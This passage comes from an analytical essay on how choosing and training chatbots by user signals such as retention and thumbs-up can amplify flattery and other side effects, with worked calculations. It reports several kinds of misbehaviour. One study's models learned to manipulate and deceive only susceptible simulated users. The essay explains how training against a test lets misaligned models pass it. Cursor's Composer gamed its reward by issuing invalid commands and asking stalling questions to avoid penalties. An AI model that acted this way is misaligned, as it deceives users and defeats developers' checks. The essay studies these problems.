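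Chai's follow-up, *Blending Is All You Need* (2024), moved further towards time spent. It cautions that retention may not match what a developer really cares about, and adds a measure of engagement based on the share of a test group that is active at a given time. That share falls as users drift away, roughly in line with αtᵞ, where t is the time since the start, α is the initial level and γ is a negative number that sets the speed of the decline. Dividing one version's curve by another's gives

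engagement ratio = (α₁ / α₂) × t^(γ₁ − γ₂)

A version's engagement can start high and decline quickly. Suppose α₁/α₂ is 1.2 and γ₁ − γ₂ is −0.1, with t in days. On the first day, version 1 has 20% more engagement than version 2. By day 3 its lead is about 8%, by day 7 it is 1% behind, and by day 30 it is 15% behind. A developer would release version 1 after a three-day test but version 2 after a month-long one.

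### Time spent and how people fared

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a study by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for 28 days. The researchers asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each participant to text, a neutral voice or a more expressive "engaging" voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics.

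People who spent more time with the chatbot were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it at the end of the month, after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. They also socialised less with other people and showed more signs of compulsive use. Dependence meant feeling a need for the chatbot and distress when separated from it. Most participants had very little dependence at the start, when the average score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5.

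The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but not the amount of use, which ranged from about 1 minute a day to nearly 28. Someone whose month was going badly might have talked to ChatGPT more and also felt lonelier, without either causing the other. The study also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether any amount of use was better or worse than none.

In the randomised part of the study, people with the engaging voice used ChatGPT for an average of 6.16 minutes a day, against 5.56 for the neutral voice and 4.35 for text. A developer choosing by time spent would pick the engaging voice, which did not have the worst outcomes. At equal amounts of use, people with either voice were less lonely and less dependent than those using text. These advantages faded among heavier users, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less and showed more compulsive use than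 heavy users of text.

Trust may connect these results to the experiments on flattery. Fang and colleagues found that people who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, and Cheng and colleagues found that agreeable answers raised trust by 6% to 9%. Users might come to trust a flattering candidate more, then depend on it, and then return more often. This is plausible, but no experiment has followed the same users through all three steps.

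### When only a few users respond

Training can also produce a model that treats only a few people badly. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to win good ratings by extreme means, including manipulation and deception. When only 2% of the simulated users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

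This is evidence about training, and the users were artificial, so it can't show how often real feedback would produce such behaviour. The experiment is also two years old, and developers now rely on much more than user ratings. But the experiment does show that a model can learn to treat users differently depending on how easily it can influence them.

If such a model became a candidate, it might do well in a live test. Suppose a developer gives it to 50,000 people, of whom 1,000 (2%) are susceptible. The usual return rate is 52%, but 90% of the susceptible users come back. That adds 380 returning users and raises the group's return rate by about 0.8 points, more than twice the typical variation due to chance. The developer would see a modest improvement in the average, with no sign that it came entirely from 1,000 people. Splitting the results by user would reveal more if the developer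 knew which users to look at.

### What longer measurements punish

A product that gets more use by serving its users badly can lose them later. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments*, a paper from Microsoft, reports that worse search results increase the number of searches during a short test, because people have to try again. Over a longer period, more people give up on the search engine. Similarly, a chat model that leaves a step out of a recipe would get an extra message, but might eventually lose the user.

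Google's researchers studied this problem in advertising. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) distinguishes the effect a company sees during an experiment from the final effect, once the product has launched and users have changed their behaviour in response. The short-term effect doesn't always predict the long-term one. *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang, 2015), a summary of the work, describes users of Google's search page becoming more or less inclined to interact with ads over time, which it calls ads sightedness and ads blindness.

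*Focus on the Long-term* (2022), a commentator's blog post, describes the commercial side of the result. Showing more ads raises revenue at first, but the additional ads are worse on average, so people look at ads less, click on them less and return less often. According to the post, Google found that it earned more in the long run by showing fewer ads, and halved the number on mobile devices.

Lengthening a test helps most with harms that users eventually recognise and blame on the product. Some users seem to have tired of flattery after the GPT-4o update, and for them it may work like a bad ad. But users recognise a bad ad as soon as they click on it, while a person whom a chatbot has wrongly convinced that their boss is plotting against them may never learn that this is false. The Claude ratings suggest that such users stay satisfied.

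Longer measurements are also harder to use. Return visits are sparse and only weakly connected to any single recommendation (Xu, Chung and colleagues, 2022, *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*). This makes it much harder to train a model on return visits, but is less of a problem for an A/B test, which compares whole versions.

Some companies have optimised directly for the long term. *Optimizing Audio Recommendations for the Long-Term* describes a podcast recommender at a large streaming service that its designers tuned for outcomes over several weeks or months, with substantial gains in performance. As with return rates, the gains could mean that listeners got better podcasts or that they formed a stronger habit.

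Companies that rank online content have looked for evidence besides clicks and visits. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) draws on a day-long discussion of 20 propositions about such evidence among 18 participants, including people from seven major platforms. It argues that these signals can improve results for both platforms and society, but are hard to use at scale because good data is scarce and the trade-offs are complicated. These conclusions rest on the judgement of experienced practitioners rather than an experiment, and they concern content ranking, not chatbots.

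### The four measures compared

In the table, a downstream effect counts as shown to raise a measure only if there is evidence linking a higher score to a change in users, not just to appeal at the moment of reading.

| Measure | Time it covers | Downstream effects shown to raise it | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | One answer or conversation | Coming to hold a false belief went with more thumbs-up in Claude conversations | Moderate for a correlation: Sharma and colleagues used over 500,000 rated conversations, but users chose whether to rate and nobody randomised the answers |
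| Side-by-side preference | The minutes spent reading two answers | None | Weak: Cheng and colleagues found higher quality ratings for agreeable answers, but each person saw only one version, and immediate appeal could explain the difference |
| Daily return | One day at a time, usually over a test of days or weeks | None separated from immediate appeal | Good that the choice of answers can raise retention, from the A/B tests of Irvine and colleagues; weak that habit or dependence does so |
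| Long-term retention | Weeks or months | None for chatbots; worse search results and additional ads lower it | Moderate for search and advertising; almost none for chatbots |

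## How strong one round of selection is

Some effects on users go with higher scores, so releasing the top-scoring model tends to increase those effects. The size of the increase depends on how many candidates there are and how much they differ. With the candidates developers are likely to have, one choice between finished models usually changes far less than the training that produced them.

### Rare traits

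Suppose a share p of the candidates that a training process could produce have some property, and the developer trains N of them. The released candidate can have the property only if at least one of the N has it. Whatever measure the developer uses to choose,

P(the released candidate has the property) ≤ N × p

Meta had 27 private variants on the main arena leaderboard. If 1 candidate in 1,000 had a habit of gradually turning users against their friends, a developer with that many candidates would have at most a 2.7% chance of releasing one with the habit. The chance would be that high only if the developer's measure favoured the habit every time it appeared. The developer would need about 693 independent tries for an even chance of training at least one such candidate.

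The limit holds even if the candidates resemble one another, though resemblance lowers the real chance. If all 27 were copies of one model, either all or none would have the habit, and the chance would be 0.1%. The limit is too loose to be useful for common properties. If one candidate in five flatters heavily, a batch of five has a 67% chance of including at least one that does.

Gradient training can go much further, because each update starts from the model that the previous update produced. Suppose a model gives a certain kind of reply once in 1,000 times, and each update raises the odds of that reply by 5%. After 142 updates, the model gives it about half the time. That is a 500-fold increase, whereas choosing among 27 candidates can make a property at most 27 times as likely. Training can then reward variations on that reply, including some that the original model would practically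 never have written. A developer could test thousands of copies of the original model without seeing these variations.

Training can go this far only with behaviour that raises its score. Myopic training would not reward turning users against their friends, and a developer with 27 candidates would very probably have none that did it.

### Traits that vary by degree

Most traits aren't simply present or absent. Every chat model flatters its users a little, and some do it more than others. For these traits, it makes more sense to ask how far the choice moves the average. If scores and traits both vary among candidates roughly along a bell curve, the answer is

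average shift in the trait = e(N) × ρ × s

Here e(N) is how far the highest of N random draws from a bell curve typically lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is about 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.54 for 10 and 2.0 for 27. The symbol ρ is the correlation between the measured score and the trait across candidates, and s is the trait's standard deviation.

The top scorer of five is expected to score about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. For each standard deviation a candidate scores above the mean, its trait is, on average, ρ standard deviations above the trait's mean. Multiplying by s converts the result into the trait's own units.

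Suppose a developer has five candidates whose scores on a flattery test have a standard deviation of 5 points, and chooses the one with the highest return rate. If return rate has a correlation of 0.3 with flattery, the choice raises flattery by an average of 1.16 × 0.3 × 5, or about 1.7 points. With a perfect correlation, the average increase would be 5.8 points. In the earlier invented example, training raised the average flattery of the batch by 21 points.

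Nobody could tell from a single release whether the return rate had favoured flattery. Selection raises the released candidate's flattery by 1.7 points on average, but it varies by about 4.9 points from one occasion to the next, so about 36% of the time the developer would release a model that flatters less than the average candidate.

Each additional candidate adds less to the shift, so the developer would need about 60 candidates to double the shift that five give. If users return less often to candidates that flatter more, ρ is negative and the same choice reduces flattery.

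### Real differences and luck

A measured score includes luck, and a developer who picks the highest score partly picks the luckiest candidate. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for separating the two. If a measured score is true quality plus independent random error, and both follow a bell curve, then

expected true lead = measured lead × V(true) / (V(true) + V(error))

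where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose a developer enters 27 candidates on an arena and each gets 1,000 votes. The random error in each score then has a standard deviation of about 11 points. If the candidates' true strengths also have a standard deviation of 11 points, the measured scores have one of about 15.6, and the top scorer leads the average by about 31 points, half of which reflects its true strength.

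If the 27 candidates were identical, the top scorer would still score about 22 points above the average by chance, just as one of the two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B scored above the other.

Luck also weakens the link between the score and any trait. In the example with 31 points, it multiplies ρ by the square root of one half, so a correlation of 0.5 between true appeal and flattery falls to 0.35 between measured score and flattery. Luck matters much less in large A/B tests. With 50,000 users on each version and a return rate near 52%, chance typically moves the rate by 0.22 percentage points. If the true rates have a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, about 83% of the winner's lead is real.

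The formula for the trait doesn't use the correlations that Yang and Chen measured. Those correlations describe shared luck on a fixed set of questions, not how much the models differ in flattery. Two candidates can answer the same mathematics questions correctly and react very differently to a user's poem. So Yang and Chen's allowance for similar variants applies to the inflation of the score, not to the shift in a trait.

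The effect of selection on the trait depends on s, the trait's spread within the batch. If a change to the training recipe makes every candidate more flattering by the same amount, the average rises but s stays the same. The developer can't undo the change by choosing carefully, because every candidate has it.

### Choosing answers and training on them

Researchers have compared selection and training most closely for single answers, where a preference model, or reward model, picks the best of N. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that picking from more answers can make it easier to find ones that score well because of the reward model's mistakes.

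Gao and colleagues wanted to check whether a high score from a reward model meant a good answer. Human judges were too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on most of these labels. They then improved a language model's answers according to a small reward model, using either best-of-N selection or reinforcement learning, and scored the results with the large one. With both methods, the large model's score rose at first and later fell, as the answers increasingly exploited the small model's mistakes.

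To measure how far each method had moved the answers, they used the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which is zero if the optimised model gives every answer exactly as often as the original did and grows as the two move apart. For best-of-N selection it has an exact formula, with log as the natural logarithm:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N

The formula follows from how selection changes each answer's probability. If a share q of all answers score lower than a given answer, that answer is N × q^(N−1) times as likely to be the best of N as to be a single random draw. KL is the average logarithm of this ratio over winning answers. The factor N contributes log N, and q^(N−1) contributes −(N − 1)/N on average.

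The result depends only on N, so it also applies to choosing among candidate models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved a related limit in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If true quality follows a bell curve, no method that moves the choice by a given KL can raise average quality by more than √(2 × KL) standard deviations. The table compares this limit with the gain from picking the best of N candidates when the score measures quality perfectly.

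| Number to choose from | KL | Largest possible gain, in standard deviations | Average gain from picking the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.81 | 1.27 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.33 | 2.16 | 2.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.44 | 3.24 |

Picking the best answer therefore makes efficient use of a small distance from the original model, but that distance grows very slowly with the number of answers. Gao and colleagues picked from as many as 60,000 answers and reached a KL of only about 10. Reaching a KL of 50 would take more than 10²² answers. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model that the previous step produced, and Gao and colleagues found that KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

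A larger KL doesn't mean a proportionately better or worse model. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needed much more KL than best-of-N selection for the same improvement, and also for the same damage. They warned against using KL to compare different methods, because a model can change in many ways that add to the KL without affecting its score. When they compared the methods at equal scores from the small reward model, the true scores looked much more alike. Reinforcement learning started with a wider gap between the two scores but eventually reached a higher true score.

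Aouad and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment with newer models and varied the amount of preference data. A reward model with 70 billion parameters stood in for people, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained these on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and used them to pick from up to 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. The best true score they could reach rose roughly in line with √log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises √log M only from 2.5 to 3.6. For the smallest reward model, log M fitted the results almost as well.

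They concluded that optimising against a reward model behaves much like using noisy preferences to pick from independent random draws. This is good support for using the simple arithmetic of selection, but they tested only best-of-N selection and an idealised substitute for reinforcement learning, and left real training and real human preferences to later work.

A measure that works well for choosing a release may not work well for training, and vice versa. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that a reward model that ranks every answer correctly is always the best one for best-of-N selection, yet can do worse in reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. This is because best-of-N selection depends only on the order of the scores, while reinforcement learning also depends on their size.

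Release selection is much weaker than the selection among answers in any of these experiments. Best-of-N selection makes a new choice for every prompt, so with 27 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, it picks one of 27¹⁰⁰⁰ possible combinations. A developer with 27 candidate models picks one of them to answer all the prompts.

### Choosing and training on the same target

Singh and colleagues tested the effect of training on arena data. They used supervised fine-tuning to make three versions of a 7-billion-parameter base model, which differed only in whether 0%, 30% or 70% of their training examples came from arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own mixture of instructions, mathematics, code and multilingual text. Each version trained for 1,300 steps on 128 examples at a time.

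The researchers then compared each version with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from arena visitors. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o judged the answers. The last column converts the win rates into rating points on the arena's chess scale.

| Share of arena data | Win rate against Llama | Equivalent rating difference from Llama |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | −205 |
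| 30% | 42.7% | −51 |
| 70% | 49.9% | −1 |

Fine-tuning on the most arena data thus gained about 204 points. To gain as much by picking the best of 27 variants, a company would need variants whose true strengths had a standard deviation of about 102 points. One of Singh and colleagues' simulations implied a standard deviation of about 27 points. With that spread, the best of 27 variants would gain about 54 points, roughly a quarter of the gain from fine-tuning.

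The 204 points are only a rough equivalent of an arena score. They come from English prompts, one opponent and an AI judge, although ArenaHard's results correlate closely with arena rankings. The starting model also had no arena data, so it had a lot of room to improve. A company that already trains on preference data would probably gain less. But Singh and colleagues did not try to tune the mixture, and a company that did might gain more.

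Part of the gain may have come from familiar questions. Singh and colleagues found that 7.3% of the prompts in their December 2024 sample reappeared word for word in January 2025. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the three versions scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, so training the model to score better with the arena's judge didn't improve its general knowledge.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) made a cleaner comparison, though with much smaller models, in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*. They trained 36,000 networks on two image and three language benchmarks. In each run they trained 30 versions of a network with different settings, then picked one version by its accuracy on the test questions and another by its accuracy on a separate set of questions.

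On the three benchmarks the researchers report in most detail, picking by the test questions raised the average test score by 0.08 to 1.58 percentage points over picking by the separate set. Networks trained directly on the test questions nearly memorised them, scoring 98.9% to 100%. On MNIST-1D, a benchmark of simplified handwritten digits, picking by the test questions raised the score of the strongest type of network from 64.59% to 65.56%, while training on them raised it to 100%.

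The small gains leave out the improvement that both ways of choosing share, such as the gain from avoiding a bad learning rate. The 100% is not evidence of ability, since a network that has memorised its test may do no better on new questions. But the comparison does measure how closely each method can fit a model to one set of questions, and the difference is very large.

The extra points that came from choosing also seem to have been luck. Fregonara and colleagues took the networks chosen on CIFAR-10, one of the image benchmarks, and tested them on 2,000 new images of the same kind. The difference in scores between the two ways of choosing was then within the ordinary variation between runs.

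### Testing for a fault or training against it

The difference between choosing and training also matters when a developer wants to remove a trait. Suppose a company has many ideas for training a model, and 10% of them produce an aligned model, one that really pursues what its developers intend. The company also has a test that 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail.

If the company keeps the test out of training and discards every model that fails, a pass is good evidence that a model is aligned. Out of 1,000 models, 100 are aligned, and 90 of those pass. Of the 900 misaligned models, 90 also pass. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned, up from 10%. The company has to train between five and six models on average to get one that passes.

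Now suppose the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training score. If a misaligned model needs only a small change to pass, such as recognising the test's questions, training will probably make that change. Nearly every misaligned model then passes the same test, so a pass leaves the chance that a model is aligned at about 10%.

This is a good argument for holding some tests back, although the 50% depends heavily on the assumed numbers. If only 1% of the ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass, a pass raises the chance to about 2%. The calculation also treats the ideas as independent, but one team produces them from shared assumptions, so a run of failures is a reason to suspect that none of them work.

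Nor does it follow that a developer should never train on such a measure. After a pass,

odds of alignment = odds before the test × (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned one passes)

Training on the measure may lower the second factor by weakening the test, but it may also raise the first by producing more aligned models. In the example, the odds that a model is aligned are 1 to 9 before the test, and passing multiplies them by 9, which gives a 50% chance. If training against the test made 60% of models aligned but every model passed, the test would be useless, but the chance of getting an aligned model would rise to 60%. Whether this happens depends on whether the training teaches the intended behaviour or only how to pass, and on how early it starts, since a weak model may be less able to fake a pass than a strong one. A company may also be unable to afford discarding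 models if each is expensive to train.

The same reasoning applies to a sycophancy test for chat models. If a developer uses the test only to choose, a good result is still some evidence that the model isn't sycophantic. But developers usually look for the highest score instead of stopping at the first candidate that passes, and they use the results to plan new candidates. The more they do this, the more the choice resembles slow training.

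### Using the same test many times

In theory, a test could quickly become unreliable if people keep choosing by it. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (2014) pointed to competitions on Kaggle, a website where entrants compete to build the most accurate predictor. Kaggle shows entrants their scores on one part of the test data during the contest and decides the winners on a part that nobody has used. The paper reported that comparing the two sets of scores frequently revealed significant overfitting, meaning that entrants had fitted their predictors to the particular examples behind the scores they could see.

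A much larger study, *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, found very little overfitting when it compared the two scores in 120 Kaggle competitions, each with at least 1,000 submissions. In the 34 that used plain accuracy, the scores matched closely in all but one, where the organisers had not divided the data at random. Even among the top 10% of entries, which had the most to gain from luck, the gap was typically less than one percentage point. The largest gaps came from competitions with very little test data, such as one that showed entrants their results on only 90 examples.

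*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) examined the same question on two image benchmarks that researchers had used for years. The researchers built new test sets, following the original procedures as closely as they could. Accuracy dropped, but the order of the models hardly changed, and the models that had gained most on the old images gained even more on the new ones. The researchers attributed the drop to slightly harder images rather than to years of choosing models by their scores on the old ones.

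Individual searches show the same pattern. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) found no such overfitting in about 60% of the searches it examined. Fregonara and colleagues found that picking by the test questions gave the same network as picking by separate questions in 40% of runs on MNIST-1D and 47% on CIFAR-10. They also ranked eight types of network on each benchmark, and the two ways of picking gave rankings that differed by at most one swap between neighbours.

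One reason is that similar models tend to make the same mistakes, which leaves fewer chances for one to score well by luck. Fregonara and colleagues tried only 30 random settings per run, and they caution that a search guided by earlier results might overfit more.

These studies give reassurance that a winner wasn't chosen by luck, but they don't show whether the measure rewards the right thing. On Kaggle, both parts of the test data normally come from the same source and are scored the same way. If a competition graded essays and its scoring favoured long ones, long essays would do well on both parts, and the study would find no overfitting. Likewise, if users return more often to a flattering model, repeating the A/B test with new users would confirm the result without revealing the problem.

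### When one choice matters most

Release selection has the most influence on traits that don't affect the training score. If a trait raises or lowers that score, thousands of updates push every candidate in the same direction. This sets the trait's average level and usually reduces the differences between candidates, leaving the developer little to choose between. If a trait doesn't affect the score, training doesn't push candidates toward the same level, and they may differ by accident, because of the order of the training examples or a side effect of some other change.

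Suppose raters don't notice whether a reply ends with a hint about something the model could explain another time. Ten candidates end an average of 20% of their replies this way, with a standard deviation of 8 points. Each 10-point increase in that share raises the return rate by half a point, so the hints account for a standard deviation of 0.4 points in the candidates' return rates. Other real differences, such as speed and accuracy, account for 0.5 points, and luck for 0.22. The combined standard deviation is about 0.68 points, since the squares add. The correlation between hints and return rate is 0.4 divided by 0.68, or 0.59.

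The developer releases the candidate with the highest return rate. The average shift is 1.54 × 0.59 × 8, or about 7.3 percentage points, so the released model typically gives hints in about 27% of its replies instead of 20%. One choice can cause this noticeable change even if no one at the company thought about hints.

If training had held the hints to a standard deviation of 4 points instead of 8, the shift would be about 2.1 points. That is about 70% smaller, because the candidates would differ less in the trait and the return rate would depend less on it.

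Bigger differences in other qualities also weaken the effect. If speed and accuracy gave the return rates a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 0.5, the correlation would fall to about 0.2 and the shift to 2.4 points, because the developer would mostly be choosing the faster or more accurate model. Selection is therefore most likely to favour a side effect late in development, when the remaining candidates are about equally capable and users' preferences depend on small differences in behaviour.

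The April 2025 test of GPT-4o took place at that stage, although flattery also affected the training reward. To estimate how much flattery the choice of HH added, an outsider would need to know how much the finalists differed in flattery and how closely flattery correlated with the return rate, but OpenAI has published neither figure.

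## How selection builds up over successive versions

In the earlier example, releasing whichever of five candidates had the highest return rate raised flattery by about 1.7 points on average. Repeating that choice can add up to a much larger change, but only if each new batch keeps some of what set the last winner apart and its candidates again differ from one another.

### Ten rounds, with and without inheritance

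Suppose the developer makes the same kind of choice ten times. Let h be the share of the winner's extra flattery that the next batch inherits on average, and let D be the released model's expected lead over the original average. Before rounding, one choice adds 1.74 points, so

D after this round = h × (D after the last round) + 1.74

If candidates inherit nothing from the previous release, every batch starts from the original average, and the tenth release is no more flattering than the first. If they inherit its flattery in full, the gains from each round of selection add up.

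| Share inherited | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 5 rounds | After 10 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Half | 1.7 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| 80% | 1.7 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 7.8 |
| All | 1.7 | 3.5 | 8.7 | 17.4 |

Partial inheritance leads to a ceiling of 1.74 / (1 − h), which is 3.5 points at one half and 8.7 at 80%.

The tenth release scores 17.4 points higher on flattery than the original average, or about 3.5 standard deviations. The original training process would produce a candidate that flatters this much about once in 4,000 attempts, yet the developer has trained only 50. Comparing all 50 in a single round would have raised flattery by 3.4 points. More rounds also make a rise in flattery more likely. With full inheritance, the chance that the released model flatters less than the original average falls from 36% after one round to about 13% after ten.

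These sums assume that every batch has the same 5-point spread. If the developer made the next batch by copying the winner five times, the candidates would be identical and flattery would stay at 1.7 points. Normally, new data, new reward weights and a new random order of examples create differences between candidates. The sums also assume that users keep returning more often to candidates that flatter more. That can't hold forever, since the public reaction to HH suggests that flattery puts many people off once it becomes obvious.

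### What the next candidates inherit

Traits carry over most directly when developers train the next candidates from the chosen version's parameters. OpenAI apparently didn't do this for the GPT-4o updates, since each involved new post-training, which the company describes as starting from a pretrained base model. If so, a manner that one version picked up in post-training would not carry over to the next through the parameters.

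A habit could still pass to the next version through the example responses used for supervised fine-tuning, since existing models wrote some of them. Suppose 20% of the current version's replies end with a hint about something it could explain another time, and human writers never add such hints. If the current version wrote 40% of the examples, about 8% of them contain a hint, and a model that imitates them faithfully will add hints at that rate. OpenAI hasn't disclosed which models write its examples, how many they write, or how heavily staff edit them.

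Training data and methods also carry over from one version to the next. OpenAI wrote in the August 2024 entry of its *Model Release Notes* that its team was constantly adding good data, removing bad data and trying new methods, guided by user feedback and offline evaluations. Examples added to please users stay in the training data until someone removes them. According to experiments and comments, ChatGPT users "tend to prefer" the update announced that day. OpenAI admitted that it couldn't say exactly how the new responses differed, so it kept the update, and presumably the data behind it, without fully knowing why users preferred it.

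The later notes show that a visible habit can also reverse. The January 2025 update made GPT-4o "a bit more enthusiastic" with emojis, and the March update reduced them. Altman's remark about "the last couple of" updates suggests that flattery lasted longer. But inheritance may not be the reason, because OpenAI kept training updates on users' preferences, which alone could have produced the flattery again each time.

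Inheritance preserves whatever the last test rewarded, usually effects that appeared within days or weeks. It doesn't itself reward later effects on users. But by the next test, many users have spent months with the current version and may prefer a candidate that resembles it. A taste that one version created can therefore help a similar candidate later, even if nobody planned it.

### Learning which recipes win

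Developers also learn from each test which kind of training produces winners. Suppose a company gives user approval a weight of 0.2 in its training score, then tests candidates trained at 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The candidate trained at 0.4 has the best return rate. Next time the company tries 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and 0.6 wins. If each extra 0.1 adds 7 points of flattery, the two tests have led to a rise of 28 points, even though no candidate was built from another's parameters.

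This is far more than the 1.7 points that come from choosing among finished models, because the test only sets the direction and thousands of training updates then move the model that way. The company is doing by hand what population-based training does when it copies settings. This also lets later effects influence myopic training. Each update still responds only to an immediate score, but the company chose the weights in that score because the candidates trained with them brought people back over the length of the test. The company intends the return visits but may not know which habit produced them.

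The clearest evidence that selection builds up over successive versions is a report by Schechner and colleagues that GPT-4o's engineers decided to keep training on user signals because the model had done so well with users. OpenAI also tests small adjustments separately before combining them, so each release can contain the results of many earlier choices. Counting releases therefore understates how often the company selects.

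One documented series of small changes involves how long OpenAI's reasoning models work on a problem by default before answering, which staff can change without any training. OpenAI says it shortened this time for GPT-5.2 Thinking at two settings on 10 January 2026, after observing that users preferred faster responses, and shortened one of them again on 3 February, based on testing. It says it is looking for the best balance between speed and quality, and users can choose a longer setting. But a person waiting for an answer notices the delay straight away, and may never learn that another minute of reasoning would have caught a mistake in their tax calculation. If tests detect delays more reliably than missed mistakes, repeated tests will tend to push the default towards speed.

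### When user signals become the training reward

When a developer trains on the same signals it uses to choose between versions, its gains on those signals are no longer limited to what selection slowly builds up. The best public description of this is *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025), from the company behind Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. The company trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions.

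In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a suggestion has a probability p of acceptance, its expected reward is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If that 28% is a relative increase, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed, since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. Users mostly gained by seeing fewer bad suggestions.

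The training uses a standard result called the policy gradient theorem. It moves the model's parameters, θ, in the direction of

the average of ∇log π(a | s, θ) × R(s, a)

Here, s is the situation in the programmer's code, a is the suggestion, π is the probability that the model makes that suggestion, and R is the reward. The term ∇log π is the direction in which to change the parameters to make the suggestion more likely. A high reward makes the change in that direction larger, and a negative reward reverses it.

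The average runs over situations drawn from a distribution that Jain writes as P(s), without θ, so the formula treats the situations as given. Under this formula, a suggestion gets no credit for leading programmers to write code that is easier to predict an hour later. Perdomo and colleagues found the same gap in repeated retraining. Cursor's real reward is more complicated and allows for further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so some credit probably reaches the next few steps of the same edit.

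Cursor releases versions much faster than most developers, which release a named model every few months. Jain reports that Cursor took 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect data for the next step. At two hours a step, Cursor could complete up to 12 steps a day. Each version starts from the parameters of the last, so it inherits everything the update doesn't change.

By March 2026 Cursor had extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. The company collects billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from users' sessions, turns users' responses into rewards and updates the model's parameters. It then runs fixed tests and releases the new version if it finds no significant regression. In an A/B test, the share of edits that stayed in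 users' code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

The fixed tests act as a gate between rounds of training, which is a mild form of release selection. The edits that stayed can be treated as a downstream result, because a programmer has to use the code for a while before deciding to keep it. But most sessions are short and users respond within an hour of a suggested edit, so the training reward covers a brief period. Jackson and colleagues expect that period to lengthen as models take on tasks that run for hours and users judge the finished result.

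Two faults in Composer's reward show how such training can go wrong. The company originally discarded examples with invalid tool commands, so the model learned to issue them on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid a penalty. Later, the model began asking clarifying questions to put off risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Without a fix, this would have sharply reduced how often it made edits. Staff noticed both problems and changed the reward.

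Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks harder to sustain, because real users want their work done and will object if it isn't, provided the reward captures what users want. The argument is fairly strong for code, where a programmer soon notices that the file hasn't changed. It is weaker for a chatbot, since users in the Claude study who had come to believe something false gave more thumbs-up than average. Staff also caught the clarifying questions by tracking how often the model made edits, and there is no equally simple count for misplaced trust.

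RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of Cursor's loop. Acceptances and rejections train a coding model, and an A/B test then checks whether the trained model has a higher acceptance rate than the original. Like OpenAI's test of HH, this A/B test measures much the same thing that training rewarded.

### The "code red" memo

In his "code red" memo of December 2025, Altman called for "better use of user signals", which seemed to mean more training of this kind at OpenAI. He also told staff to pause side projects, such as the Sora video generator, for eight weeks. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, the improvements he wanted included speed, reliability and personalisation.

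Training on users' one-click ratings is close to myopic. But Schechner and colleagues reported that the method appealed to OpenAI because it had significantly raised engagement, as shown on internal dashboards of daily active users. The company thus favoured a signal that takes a second to give because of a result that builds up over weeks or months. Altman evidently intended the growth in use, but there is no sign that he intended the side effects.

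The memo is evidence of what Altman asked for, but gives little information about how OpenAI trained the models that followed. OpenAI wrote that GPT-5.3 Instant, released in March 2026, "directly reflects user feedback" on tone, relevance and the flow of conversation. That could mean that OpenAI used clicks as a reward, or that staff read complaints and rewrote the training examples by hand. In the second case, staff decide which user requests to follow.

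### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

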